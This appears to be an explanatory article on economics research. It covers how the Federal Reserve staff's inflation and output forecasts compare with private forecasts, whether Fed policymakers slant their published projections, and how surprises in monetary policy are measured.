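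The economist Christopher Sims reexamined the question in 2002 with data from 1979 to 1995. *Revisiting the Greenbook's Relative Forecasting Performance* (Hubert, 2014), which surveys this literature and adds new tests, reports that Sims also found the staff's inflation forecasts to be the most accurate, though not much more accurate than those of the Fed's own economic model. Sims then used factor analysis, which separates what several forecasts have in common from what is specific to each, and found that the staff had a strong lead over private forecasters on inflation and a negligible one on output.

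### How the lead shrank

D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, added ten years to the Romers' data, which stopped at the end of 1991, and split the record at that point. The Great Moderation was the long period of calmer growth and inflation that began in the mid-1980s. They compared the staff with the Survey of Professional Forecasters and with a naive forecast, which predicts that inflation will equal its average over the past four quarters. The table shows their results for inflation four quarters ahead, with mean squared errors calculated from the ratios they report.

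| | 1974–1991 | 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, naive forecast | 6.51 | 0.93 |
| Mean squared error, private forecast | 4.04 | 1.10 |
| Mean squared error, staff forecast | 2.47 | 0.71 |
| Regression weight on private forecast | −0.53 | 0.34 |
| Regression weight on staff forecast | 1.57 | 0.28 |

The regression suggests that the staff's lead collapsed in the second period, when neither forecast's weight was statistically distinguishable from zero. D'Agostino and Whelan concluded that the staff kept their lead only at very short horizons. For the current quarter, the staff forecast still got a weight of 0.71, against 0.20 for the private one.

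Measured by mean squared error, however, the staff's proportional lead over private forecasters hardly changed. The staff's error was 39 percent lower in the first period and 36 percent lower in the second. The absolute gap fell from about 1.6 to 0.4 because inflation varied much less. Ten years is a short record, though, and over that decade the staff didn't reliably beat even the naive forecast.

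Gamber and Smith (2009), in *Are the Fed's inflation forecasts still superior to the private sector's?*, similarly found that the staff's errors were still significantly smaller than those of private forecasters, but that the gap had narrowed considerably since the mid-1980s, especially after 1994. Hubert, using data up to 2001, also found a narrower but still substantial lead. He found that it grew with the length of the forecast, the opposite of what D'Agostino and Whelan found for the 1990s. Hubert's main estimates pool the whole period, so the 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation moved most, strongly influence them.

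Other pooled samples can also show a clear average lead that had faded well before the sample ended. Jung, El-Shagi and Giesen (2014), in *Does the federal reserve staff still beat private forecasters?*, confirmed that the staff forecast both inflation and output better than private forecasters over 1968 to 2006. But they found that the relative performance of the two groups was unstable when the economy changed a great deal, as during the oil price shocks and the Great Moderation. The staff did relatively better when uncertainty was high.

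Splitting the sample has a problem too, since a researcher can pick a convenient date. Hoesch and colleagues avoided this by running the regression on a moving window of 60 committee meetings, about seven and a half years, from 1984 to 2015. They also required stronger evidence to call a result significant, because someone who looks at many windows will find an apparent lead in some of them by luck.

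Until the early 2000s, the staff forecast contained information about inflation in the current and next quarters that the Blue Chip forecast lacked. The staff had only a sporadic advantage two to four quarters ahead. Measured by mean squared error, the staff's lead on inflation faded during the 1990s. Even the short-range lead that had survived in D'Agostino and Whelan's data was therefore gone by the end of this sample. The exact date is uncertain, because a test for sudden breaks estimated one in March 2003 for inflation two to four quarters ahead, with a margin of error from November 1995 to August 2008.

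Guisinger and colleagues found that from 1994 to 2016, neither forecast was much use a year ahead. Before 1994, the regression gave the staff forecast a weight of 1.18 and Blue Chip a weight of −0.32. In the later period, the weights were 0.10 and −0.19 and the constant a was 2.05, so someone who had both forecasts would have done best by nearly ignoring them and predicting about 2 percent every time.

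### Consumer prices from 1980 to 2019

The longest recent comparison covers consumer prices. *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* (Chudik and Martínez García, Dallas Fed, May 2026) compares 318 staff forecasts made between July 1980 and December 2019 with Blue Chip forecasts from the same months. Each forecast covers the headline consumer price index (CPI) over the next four quarters. The staff may have had slightly more data, since Blue Chip often comes out a few days earlier in the month.

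In the table, an error is actual inflation minus the forecast, so a positive error means inflation was higher than predicted. A figure of 2.17 at the 95th percentile means inflation exceeded the forecast by more than 2.17 points about one time in 20.

| | Staff | Blue Chip | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.54 |
| Error at the 5th percentile | −2.63 | −2.61 | −2.51 |
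| Error at the 10th percentile | −1.84 | −2.04 | −1.93 |
| Error at the 90th percentile | 1.61 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| Error at the 95th percentile | 2.17 | 1.60 | 1.87 |

Overall, the staff and private forecasts were about equally accurate. The staff's mean squared error was about 3 percent higher, which means a typical miss of 1.28 points, against 1.26 for private forecasters. That difference is too small to matter to anyone setting interest rates, and it may be luck. Staff forecasts made six weeks apart cover nearly the same four quarters, so the 318 forecasts provide much less evidence than 318 independent ones would.

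The average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either one because their errors partly canceled. The three mean squared errors imply a correlation of about 0.92 between the two forecasts' errors. By the formula above, the best weight on the staff forecast was about 40 percent. So the staff knew something that Blue Chip's panel didn't, even though their forecasts were slightly less accurate overall.

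The staff differed most from private forecasters in the pattern of their errors. When inflation came out much higher than expected, the staff's errors were larger, by about 0.4 points at the 90th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. When inflation came out lower than expected, the staff did better by 0.2 points at the 10th percentile but no better at the 5th. Their advantage on the "downside inflation surprises" in the study's title is therefore fairly small, while their disadvantage on upside surprises is clear. A central bank worried about inflation getting out of hand would probably prefer the opposite pattern.

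Staff and Blue Chip forecasts tied overall, but the staff were more accurate in the earlier part of the record, and Blue Chip was generally more accurate from the early 2000s onward. Chudik and Martínez García found this by calculating mean squared errors over 100 forecasts at a time. The change began around the deflation scare of the early 2000s, when some staff forecasts departed noticeably from private ones and turned out to be wrong. Staff forecasts tended to move sharply, while the Blue Chip consensus changed slowly and stayed close to recent inflation.

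This study covers only headline consumer prices, which limits how far it contradicts the others. The headline index includes food and energy, and a jump in oil prices will surprise both groups, which tends to make their accuracy look similar. The Romers, Hoesch and colleagues, and most other researchers used the GDP deflator, for which the staff's lead was larger to begin with and lasted longer in some tests. The Dallas Fed result also leaves open whether the staff are better at forecasting core inflation.

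In *Forecasting US Inflation in Real Time*, Fulton and Hubrich (2021) tested the staff forecasts, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and several statistical models on inflation between 1999 and 2019. They found that simple models were hard to beat.

### Output and unemployment

The Romers found that the staff had as much extra information about output as about inflation, and more about the current quarter. But the weights on the staff forecasts ranged from well below 1, where private forecasts were still worth using, to well above it. Sims and Hubert found that neither the staff nor private forecasters had a real advantage in forecasting output.

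D'Agostino and Whelan found that the staff did badly after 1991. For growth four quarters ahead, the staff's mean squared error was 29 percent higher than that of a naive forecast that growth would equal its past average. The private forecasters' error was 6 percent higher than the naive forecast's. The regression gave the staff forecast a weight of −0.97, so a higher staff forecast was a reason to expect lower growth.

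Paul reached almost the opposite conclusion with data from 1980 to 2013. He compared each staff forecast with the Blue Chip forecast from the following month, which gave private forecasters a small advantage. Blue Chip got a positive weight for the current quarter and the next two. Further ahead, its weight turned negative, while the staff's weight reached 0.85 at four to five quarters. He found similar results for unemployment.

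These findings are hard to reconcile, but the method probably explains part of the difference. Paul's regression produces one set of weights for 34 years. Hoesch and colleagues, who also used Blue Chip but let the weights change over time, found that the staff had only an occasional advantage on growth beyond the next quarter. By mean squared error, they found that the staff led on growth only for the current quarter, and that this lead disappeared in the late 1990s. The staff forecast can still get a high weight in a pooled regression, because the weight measures what it adds to the private forecast rather than which of the two is more accurate.

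For unemployment, Hoesch and colleagues found that the staff forecast of the current quarter kept adding information throughout the sample, which ended in 2015. The staff and Blue Chip forecasts had about the same mean squared error, except that the staff's was occasionally lower two to four quarters ahead.

### Why the staff led, and why they stopped

The Romers thought the staff were better at processing and interpreting information, because the Fed spends far more on forecasting than even the largest commercial forecaster. They rejected early access to official statistics as the explanation. The Fed gets most figures no more than a few days before the public, and that head start should help most with forecasts of the current quarter, where the staff's lead on inflation was smallest. Output was a partial exception, because the Fed itself compiles the index of industrial production.

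A large staff does seem to help with near-term forecasts. D'Agostino and Whelan describe Fed analysts who each follow a narrow part of the economy and track details such as changes in state sales taxes and discounts on cars. (Whelan had worked on the Fed's price forecasts.) But staff size can't be the whole explanation, since the Fed still had its large staff in the 1990s, when its lead in year-ahead forecasts disappeared.

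The Fed also has some information that outsiders can't get by hiring more economists. Its examiners give the banks it supervises confidential ratings. Hubert describes research by Peek, Rosengren and Tootell, who found that these ratings would have improved private forecasts of inflation and unemployment, even a year after examiners had gathered the information. Hubert's own analysis attributed the staff's lead to better information about coming shocks rather than a better model of the economy. Sims had instead concluded that the staff were better at forecasting the predictable part of inflation, so it is unclear which mattered more.

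#### Knowledge of the Fed's own plans

The staff may also have been better at guessing what the committee would do with interest rates, which influence the outcomes the staff forecast. During the Volcker years, for example, a forecaster who knew how determined the committee was to reduce inflation would have predicted a larger fall.

The Romers gave two reasons to doubt that knowing the committee's plans explained the staff's lead. Interest rates take at least three or four quarters to affect prices, yet the staff's forecasts were more accurate even one or two quarters ahead. And if the staff's only advantage had been knowing the committee's plans, they would have forecast higher inflation than outsiders just before the Fed cut rates. Instead, their inflation forecasts tended to be higher than private ones when the Fed was about to raise rates, as they would be if the staff had foreseen rising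 inflation.

Guisinger and colleagues tested more directly whether the staff's advantage came from knowing the path of interest rates. They used the prices of Eurodollar futures, which reflect traders' expectations of short-term interest rates, to find periods when the staff's assumption about rates was right and the market's was wrong. In those periods, the data were consistent with Blue Chip's forecast adding no useful information to the staff's at horizons of two quarters or more. When the staff and the market had both been right about rates, or both wrong, the data at those horizons were inconsistent with this. The researchers concluded that knowing the path of rates was a main source of the staff's advantage.

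Their estimated weights don't support this very well. Two, three and four quarters ahead, the staff forecast got weights of 0.70, 0.56 and 0.54 when only the staff were right about rates, and 0.65, 0.69 and 0.61 when the two sides were level. The staff forecast was worth about the same in both cases. The test gave different answers mostly because one group contained only 42 to 62 forecasts and the other 140 to 160, and a hypothesis is harder to reject with less data. The definition of being right was also loose. If the actual rate one quarter ahead was 4 percent, any expectation between 2 and 6 percent counted as correct.

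Guisinger and colleagues also estimated that, for forecasts beyond the current quarter, better knowledge of interest rates accounted for between 20 and 30 percent of the gap in mean squared error on average. That estimate seems more reliable, and it implies that most of the staff's lead came from something else.

#### Calmer inflation and a more open Fed

When inflation hardly moves, skill gives a forecaster less of an advantage. Gamber and Smith argued that this had narrowed the Fed staff's lead over private forecasters. In D'Agostino and Whelan's data, the carryover from one quarter's inflation to the next fell from 0.84 before 1992 to 0.32 afterward. The staff and private forecasts together accounted for 65 percent of the variation in inflation four quarters ahead in the earlier period and 10 percent in the later one.

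A calm economy can explain why the gap between the two groups shrank, but it doesn't easily explain why Blue Chip moved ahead on consumer prices. Chudik and Martínez García found that forecast errors grew again after the 2008 financial crisis to a size last seen in the early 1990s, and the staff didn't regain their lead.

The Fed also became much more open over the same period. In February 1994 it began announcing changes in interest rates, and it later added regular post-meeting statements, hints about future rates and published projections. Outsiders had to guess less about how the committee saw the economy or how much inflation it would tolerate. Hoesch and colleagues found that several of the breaks in the staff's lead fell near such changes, including one close to August 2003, when the committee began to say how long it expected to keep rates low. But the Fed changed its communications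 so often in these years that almost any break would have fallen near a change.

Other evidence fits this explanation better. Hoesch and colleagues found that staff and private forecasts of the current quarter's growth and interest rates became more alike over time. They also cite Neil Ericsson, who showed that outsiders can use the minutes of Fed meetings to estimate the staff's growth forecast years before its release. If private forecasters caught up by learning what the staff thought, the staff lost their lead without getting worse at forecasting.

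### What a forecasting contest cannot show

The Fed's influence on the economy makes forecast accuracy scores hard to interpret. Suppose the staff assume unchanged interest rates and correctly foresee that inflation would then rise to 4 percent. The committee believes them and raises rates enough to hold inflation to 2.2 percent, near its 2 percent target. The staff have missed by 1.8 points and an outsider who predicts 2 percent every year has missed by only 0.2, even though inflation stayed low only because the committee acted on the staff's correct forecast.

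The regression leads to the same mistake. If this happens every year, inflation moves by a tenth of a point for each point of change in the staff forecast, and the regression gives the staff forecast a weight of 0.1 even if the staff foresee every shock perfectly. Guisinger and colleagues' estimate for the staff a year ahead after 1994 was also 0.10. That estimate could mean that the staff knew almost nothing of use, or that the committee had already acted on nearly everything the staff knew.

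How far this applies to the real Fed depends on what the staff assume about interest rates. If they allow for the committee's response, they will forecast 2.2 percent and score well. Hoesch and colleagues say the staff assume a hypothetical policy path that isn't meant to predict the committee's decisions, but they think the difference may be minor for forecasts of the next few quarters. D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that something like this did happen. In their account, much of the earlier movement in inflation had been predictable only to Fed insiders, and its disappearance contributed to the calm.

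Influence can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are, as when firms set their prices based on the Fed's view. Neither test can distinguish this effect from real skill, because both use only forecasts and outcomes.

### Forecasts of the pandemic inflation that are still secret

The Fed has not yet released its staff forecasts from 2021 onward, so nobody outside the Fed can check how well the staff predicted the worst inflation in 40 years. The 2021 forecasts should come out next, and those from 2022 a year later. The 2020 forecasts are public, but Chudik and Martínez García's comparison stops at the end of 2019.

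The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compared inflation forecasts by households, professional forecasters and the Fed's policymakers between 2020 and 2024, and found that all three groups made large errors. It didn't cover the Fed staff's forecasts.

The minutes of Fed meetings give some evidence of what the sealed forecasts contain. In September 2021 the staff predicted that inflation would fall back below 2 percent in 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Fed staff says Wall Street is getting inflation call all wrong*. The Fed's preferred measure had just shown prices rising 4.3 percent in a year, and Wall Street forecasters had already raised their predictions. Inflation has been above 2 percent ever since. Before the pandemic, the staff made larger errors than Blue Chip when inflation was much higher than expected, so the sealed forecasts may well show private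 forecasters further ahead.

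## Does the Federal Reserve publish what it expects?

Fed policymakers' published inflation projections have been slightly higher, on average, than their staff's confidential forecasts. Most of that gap probably doesn't come from an attempt to mislead the public. The best evidence of slanted forecasts concerns individual officials who wanted to sway their colleagues.

Once a staff forecast becomes public, researchers can compare it with the projections policymakers published. But the staff forecast is an imperfect record of what policymakers expected, because they may have honestly disagreed with their staff or assumed different interest rates.

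### Small gaps in one direction since 2007

Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* pairs the median of policymakers' projections with the staff forecast from the same meeting. It covers 2007 to 2017 and has 142 pairs from about 40 meetings, with forecasts for the current year and the next two or three.

| | Policymakers higher | Policymakers lower | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
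| Headline inflation | 75% | 1% | 23% |
| Core inflation | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Unemployment | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Growth | 38% | 43% | 19% |

Policymakers' headline inflation projection was lower than the staff's in only two of the 142 pairs. Pairs from the same meeting aren't independent, but a split this lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps were small. For inflation in the following year, they averaged 0.24 percentage points on the headline measure and 0.16 on core.

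Inflation was below the Fed's 2 percent target for most of these years, so a higher projection was usually closer to the target. The shading formula predicts a gap in that direction if people raise prices when the Fed's forecast rises.

However, a policymakers' projection that is closer to the target than the staff's forecast isn't necessarily wrong. In December 2015, the Fed raised interest rates after seven years near zero. Policymakers projected 1.6 percent inflation for 2016, on both the headline and core measures, while the staff forecast 1.2 percent headline and 1.4 percent core. Policymakers had a motive to project higher inflation, because a rate increase is easier to defend if inflation is on its way back to 2 percent. But headline inflation came out at 1.7 percent and core at 1.8, so their projections were more accurate than the staff's on both measures.

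Publishing the projection probably didn't make it accurate. Even with a pass-through of 0.2, publishing 1.6 percent instead of 1.2 percent would have added only 0.08 percentage points to inflation. It is also unclear how much credit the policymakers deserve, because many of them had assumed four rate increases in 2016 and the committee made one.

Over the whole decade, the two sets of forecasts were almost equally accurate, and they tended to miss in the same direction at the same time. Policymakers could still have shaded their forecasts. Suppose the staff's inflation forecasts are unbiased and typically miss by 0.84 points, and policymakers add 0.24 points to them every time. The policymakers' typical miss would be 0.87 points, a difference far too small to detect in forty meetings.

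A more recent case counts against the idea that policymakers shift their forecasts toward the target. According to the minutes of the June 2023 meeting, the staff expected headline inflation of 3.0 percent and core inflation of 3.7 percent that year, while the policymakers' median forecasts were 3.2 and 3.9 percent. Inflation was above the target at the time, so shifting toward the target would have made the policymakers' forecasts lower than the staff's.

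### Policymakers against their staff, 1979 to 2001

Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, asked whether policymakers improve on the staff forecast. In the period they studied, the Fed published policymakers' forecasts only twice a year, as ranges, in a report to Congress. The Romers usually used the midpoint of the range that excluded the few highest and lowest forecasts. They then estimated how much weight someone with both forecasts should give each, as in their earlier work on private forecasters.

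| | Weight on staff | Weight on policymakers | Staff mean squared error | Policymakers' mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Growth | 0.25 | 0.63 | 2.10 | 1.99 |

The best way to predict inflation and unemployment was to use the staff forecast and ignore the policymakers' forecast. Policymakers should at least have matched their staff, because they saw the staff forecast first and could have copied it. They also had up to two weeks of additional data. The Romers concluded that policymakers' attempts to improve these staff forecasts made them worse.

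The result for growth is less clear because neither weight was statistically distinguishable from zero. When the Romers split the record at 1991, policymakers' forecasts did better in the later half. The weight on their growth forecasts rose from about zero to 1.74, and the weight on their unemployment forecasts rose from −0.66 to 0.35. The weight on their inflation forecasts was still negative, at −0.22.

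Policymakers' inflation forecasts in this period averaged 0.13 percentage points higher than the staff's, which were already too high by 0.25 points on average. Inflation was above 2 percent for most of these years, and the Fed wanted it lower. If officials had thought a lower forecast would help bring inflation down, they would have shaded their forecasts down, not up.

The Romers also found that the gaps between policymakers' and staff forecasts helped to predict interest rates. When policymakers forecast inflation one point higher than the staff did, the Fed raised rates by about 0.3 points more than it usually would in response to the staff forecast. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.2, and gaps of a full point were rare. A gap of typical size, about 0.28 points, would correspond to a rate difference of less than a tenth of a point.

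The transcripts of closed meetings give some idea of the reasons for this. In July 1979, Governor Henry Wallich told his colleagues that "we may be underestimating inflation" and wanted room to raise rates. In February 1991, chairman Alan Greenspan thought the staff's inflation forecast was too high and suggested that rates might have to come down further as insurance. In February 1982, the two forecasts also differed widely, but officials seem to have acted mainly on the growth of the money supply.

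In 1979 and 1991, policymakers privately disagreed with the staff's forecasts and set interest rates based on their own, which suggests they believed them. The evidence from 1982 is weaker, because officials who have decided to raise rates for other reasons may choose a forecast to match.

### Forecasts as a guard against bad outcomes

Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, replied that the Romers were comparing two different kinds of forecast. They argued that the staff's forecasts describe what they expect to happen, while policymakers publish a worst case they use to choose a safe policy.

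In their model, the committee knows that the staff's model of the economy may be wrong. It imagines an opponent who alters the staff's model to do as much harm as possible but is penalized for each change. A low penalty means that the committee seriously doubts the staff's model. The committee sets the interest rate that works best against this opponent and publishes its forecast for the altered economy.

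Ellison and Sargent simulated such a committee and ran the Romers' regression on the results. For inflation, the regression gave the staff forecast a weight of 1.22 and the committee's forecast a weight of −0.16. The committee's mean squared error was 4.26, compared with 3.36 for the staff. A committee that guards sensibly against bad outcomes would therefore look like one that misuses its staff's work on the Romers' tests. The interest rates it sets would also respond to the gap between the two forecasts, because it acts on its worst case.

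Policymakers forecast lower unemployment than the staff did, by 0.06 points on average, which is awkward for this theory because lower unemployment doesn't sound like a worst case. In the model, however, low unemployment combined with high inflation can be a sign of worse trouble later. Ellison and Sargent matched both average gaps by choosing the values of two penalties, so the match is weak evidence for the theory. They also concede that it is "open to debate" whether officials see their own work this way. The theory fits the 2010s poorly, because the usual worry then was that inflation would stay too low, yet policymakers projected more of it than the staff did.

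If Ellison and Sargent are right, the Fed did not publish what it expected in those years, because it was being cautious about its own decisions. It would have misled readers who took the numbers as ordinary forecasts, but not intentionally.

#### When some errors cost more than others

A forecaster can also lean in one direction because errors in the other direction do more damage, which economists call asymmetric loss. Suppose that each point by which inflation exceeds the forecast does three times as much damage as each point by which it falls short. The best forecast is then the number that inflation has a 75 percent chance of staying below. Inflation is a third as likely to exceed that number as to fall short of it, which offsets the greater damage. If the forecaster expects inflation to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of one point, the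 forecaster will write down 2.67 percent.

Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, used this idea to explain why the staff forecast too little inflation from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too much from then until mid-1998. Capistrán worked backward from the errors to the preferences that would make them rational. The Fed seems to have been more averse to inflation above its implicit target than below it after 1979, and less averse before.

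The staff can't have meant these errors to influence the public, which wouldn't see the forecasts for five years. But if Capistrán is right, even the confidential forecasts don't simply record what the staff thought most likely, and comparing them with the published forecasts will miss any slant the two share.

The same errors have a simpler explanation, though. *Central Bank Forecasting* (Binder and Sekkel, 2023), a survey of the literature, cites work by Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan, who attribute the low forecasts of the 1970s to unpredictable oil shocks and the high ones of the 1980s to Volcker's campaign against inflation. Forecasters who were merely surprised would make much the same errors. Inferring forecasters' preferences from their errors can therefore make almost any run of one-sided misses look deliberate.

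### The influence of outside forecasts

Policymakers may also give weight to other people's predictions. In *Do Central Banks' Forecasts Take Into Account Public Opinion and Views?*, Nunes compared policymakers' forecasts to Congress with those of the White House, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Fed's staff. On average, the policymakers' forecast fell between the staff's and the outsiders'. For example, the staff's inflation forecasts averaged 4.17 percent, the policymakers' 4.31 and the White House's 4.39.

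For each point by which the White House's inflation forecast exceeded the staff's, policymakers' inflation forecasts were about a quarter of a point higher. For unemployment, they were about 0.4 points higher. Policymakers gave the White House's forecasts more weight than accuracy alone would justify. For inflation, the best weight was about zero, so policymakers would have done better to adopt the staff's forecast.

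Nunes suggests that this may suit a committee whose job includes representing a range of public views. There is also a technical defense. The forecaster with the best record may not stay the most accurate, so averaging several forecasts is a common precaution. Policymakers' weights were mostly between equal weights and the weights that would have been best in hindsight.

The outside forecasts were finished before the Fed's, so outsiders probably weren't copying policymakers. Nunes doesn't claim that policymakers were copying outsiders either. The two groups may have shared views that the staff didn't hold. The same pattern would appear if officials moved their forecasts toward the consensus to avoid criticism, which would be a mild form of shading.

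### Different assumptions about interest rates

Honest forecasts can also differ because policymakers assume the interest rates they favor, whereas for long periods the staff assumed that rates would not change. The Fed study *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts* (Berge, Chang and Sinha, 2019) tested whether forecasters properly use their interest-rate assumptions. It examined the staff forecast and the two main private surveys, mostly with data from 1984 onward.

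They first checked whether forecasters who changed their expected path of interest rates also changed their economic forecasts, and found that they did. They then checked whether those changes predicted later errors. If forecasters who raise their expected path of interest rates don't lower their inflation forecasts enough, inflation will tend to come out lower than they forecast, and an outsider could have predicted the error.

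Berge and colleagues found no strong evidence of such bias in any of the three forecasts. The main exception was a small error in the unemployment forecast for a year ahead, which tended to be 0.02 to 0.03 points too high when the staff raised their interest-rate path by a quarter point.

The study didn't cover policymakers' projections, so it gives some assurance only about the staff's. It can't show how much of the gap between the two sets of projections comes from different assumed interest rates.

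Lower interest rates should mean more inflation and less unemployment, so the direction of the gaps offers a rough test of whether different rate assumptions explain them. Between 1979 and 2001, policymakers forecast more inflation and less unemployment than the staff, as they would if they had assumed lower rates. Between 2007 and 2017, they usually projected more inflation than the staff, but they also projected higher unemployment more often than lower, which different rate assumptions alone can't easily explain.

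### Officials who want to win an argument

An individual official may have more reason to slant a forecast than the committee as a whole. Colleagues can see the individual forecasts in a staff summary, but the public doesn't learn who submitted which for ten years. An official who wants higher rates can therefore submit a high inflation forecast to support the case.

Michael McCracken argued in the St. Louis Fed's *National Economic Trends* (2010) that an inflation "hawk," who favors higher rates, has an incentive to predict very high inflation, while a "dove" has an incentive to predict low inflation. Using data from 1983 to 2008, McCracken compared two ways of turning the published ranges into a single forecast. The first took the midpoint between the highest and lowest forecasts, and the second took the midpoint after dropping the three highest and three lowest.

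Dropping the extremes made the inflation forecasts more accurate at all three horizons. At 12 months, the mean squared error fell from 0.56 to 0.48. But it made the growth forecasts and most of the unemployment forecasts less accurate. McCracken suggests that officials may exaggerate only their inflation forecasts. However, officials with extreme forecasts may simply be wrong, and if hawks and doves exaggerated equally, their exaggerations would cancel in the midpoint.

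In *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, Tillmann (2011) examined individual forecasts, including those of regional bank presidents without a vote that year. He found that non-voters who favored tighter policy predicted more inflation than the consensus, while those who favored looser policy predicted less. He concluded that non-voters use their forecasts to influence the debate because they can't vote on the decision.

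*The Forecasts of Individual FOMC Members* (Marquez and Kalfa, 2021) covers a longer record, from 1992 to 2007, and finds that voting status made no significant difference. Voters' inflation forecasts were 0.02 points higher than non-voters', after allowing for education and region. Marquez and Kalfa say that this doesn't support Tillmann, but the two tests are different. Theirs compares average forecasts, so it could miss non-voters who slant their forecasts in opposite directions. If one adds 0.3 points to argue for higher rates and another subtracts 0.3 to argue for lower ones, the average doesn't change.

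Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate monetary policy and forecast disagreement at the FOMC*, gives stronger evidence against exaggeration, at least among voters. Officials who voted for higher rates than the majority also forecast more inflation and less unemployment. He suggests that they were predicting what would happen at the lower rate the majority had chosen. An official who wants a rate of 5 percent and gets 4.75 may reasonably expect a little more inflation as a result.

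Schultefrankenfeld looked for exaggeration among officials who had just switched between voting with the majority and dissenting. If they were using forecasts to dramatize their new position, they should have changed their forecasts more than others did, but they changed them less.

His explanation has a problem. The Fed tells officials to base their forecasts on the interest rates they favor, so losing the vote would give a hawk who followed those instructions no reason to forecast more inflation. The simplest explanation may be that some officials expect more inflation than others, and so vote for higher rates.

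One reason officials might sincerely differ is that they have lived through different inflation. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017) found that officials' past experience of inflation helped to predict their votes, the tone of their speeches and their inflation projections.

Regional loyalties also seem to affect forecasts. Eichler and Lähner (2018), in *Regional, Individual and Political Determinants of FOMC Members' Key Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that bank presidents from districts with higher unemployment forecast lower inflation and higher unemployment for the whole country. The effect was larger for presidents without a vote, and in the year before a president came up for election. Sincere views shaped by local conditions don't explain why the effect was larger in these cases, so this is some of the better evidence that presidents forecast strategically.

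Even if some officials exaggerate, the effect on the published median is limited. If the median is below 3 percent, a hawk who raises a forecast from 3 percent to 4 doesn't move it. Strategic forecasting by a few officials therefore can't explain why the median was so often above the staff forecast from 2007 to 2017.

### Forecasts close to target at other central banks

Charemza and Ladley (2016), in *Central banks' forecasts and their bias*, found that in countries where the central bank has an inflation target, inflation forecasts prepared for the committees that set interest rates may be biased toward the target. They found no clear evidence of this bias in other inflation forecasts. They then modeled how a committee's votes are distorted when someone can manipulate the forecasts it relies on, a case in which the slanted forecast is aimed at the committee rather than the public.

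The European Central Bank's record is similar. Binder and Sekkel report that its staff's inflation projections were unbiased on average, but persistently too low before the financial crisis and too high after 2013. Inflation was a little above the bank's goal in the earlier period and mostly well below it in the later one, so the projections erred toward the goal in both. Shading would produce this pattern, but so would an honest overestimate of the bank's ability to get inflation back to target.

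An honest central bank should predict that it will come close to its target. Goodhart and Pradhan point out in *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two Year) Forecasting* that central banks normally set policy so that inflation reaches the target within two years. A bank that forecast anything else two years out would be admitting that it had set the wrong interest rate. A two-year forecast of 2 percent therefore reveals little about whether the bank is candid.

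Comparing published and confidential forecasts would help, but few central banks make this possible. The European Central Bank publishes its staff's projections, and its governing council makes none of its own. The Bank of England publishes its committee's forecast but no separate staff version.

Canada is a useful exception because its central bank, like the Fed, releases staff forecasts after five years. According to Binder and Sekkel, the published inflation forecasts were more accurate than the staff's, but the published growth forecasts were not. Canadian policymakers get surveys of businesses and consumers after they see the staff's numbers, which may partly explain why their inflation forecasts were more accurate. A published forecast can therefore differ from the confidential one because it is more accurate.

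### How strong the case for deliberate shading is

The two periods of Fed data suit different explanations.

| Explanation | 1979–2001: policymakers forecast more inflation and less unemployment than staff | 2007–2017: policymakers usually projected more inflation, and more often higher unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Shading toward low, stable inflation | Wrong direction | Right direction for inflation |
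| Lower assumed interest rates | Fits both gaps | Fits inflation only |
| Caution about bad outcomes | Fits if high inflation was the main fear | Fits poorly |
| Weight on outside forecasts | Fits | Nunes's data are mostly too early |

The evidence that the committee deliberately shades its published inflation forecast is weak. Policymakers forecast higher inflation than the staff did both in the 1980s, when inflation was above the Fed's goal, and in the 2010s, when it was below. If a higher forecast raises inflation, the committee should have published lower numbers than the staff's in the 1980s. If a higher forecast makes people hold prices down, the committee should have published lower numbers in the 2010s. Deliberate shading could explain both periods if the effect of forecasts changed direction between them, but nobody has shown that it did.

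Deliberate shading is hardest to rule out for 2007 to 2017, when the gap was in the direction of the target and the committee had a reason to sound confident about reaching it. Any shading would have been small, because the whole gap was about a quarter of a point, well within the range of ordinary forecast error. There is better evidence that individual officials slant their forecasts, particularly those without a vote, but it comes mostly from the 1990s and early 2000s, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

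After five years, the Fed releases each official's projections, with a number in place of the name. Researchers could use these to check whether officials who assumed lower interest rates also projected higher inflation. That would measure how much of the gap comes from different assumptions, but it wouldn't show whether officials believed their own forecasts.

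## Do Federal Reserve statements move other people's forecasts?

Whether or not Fed officials believe their own projections, publishing them can change inflation only if other people respond. Investors clearly do, since bond and futures prices jump within minutes of a Fed announcement. It is harder to tell whether outside economists change their growth and inflation forecasts because of what the Fed says. If they do, comparisons of accuracy between the Fed's staff and private forecasters need to be reexamined, because some private forecasters may have based their forecasts partly on the Fed's statements.

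### Measuring a surprise in half an hour

An announcement that everyone expects has little effect when it comes. If traders are certain on Tuesday that the Fed will raise its interest rate by a quarter point on Wednesday, bond prices already reflect the increase. Economists therefore try to measure only the part of an announcement that investors didn't expect.

Prices of futures contracts on the Fed's interest rate can be used to measure how much an announcement surprised traders. These contracts pay 100 minus the average rate over a particular month, so a price of 95.90 means that traders expect a rate of about 4.10 percent. Suppose the price falls from 95.90 shortly before an announcement to 95.80 shortly after. Traders now expect about 4.20 percent, so the surprise was a tenth of a percentage point.

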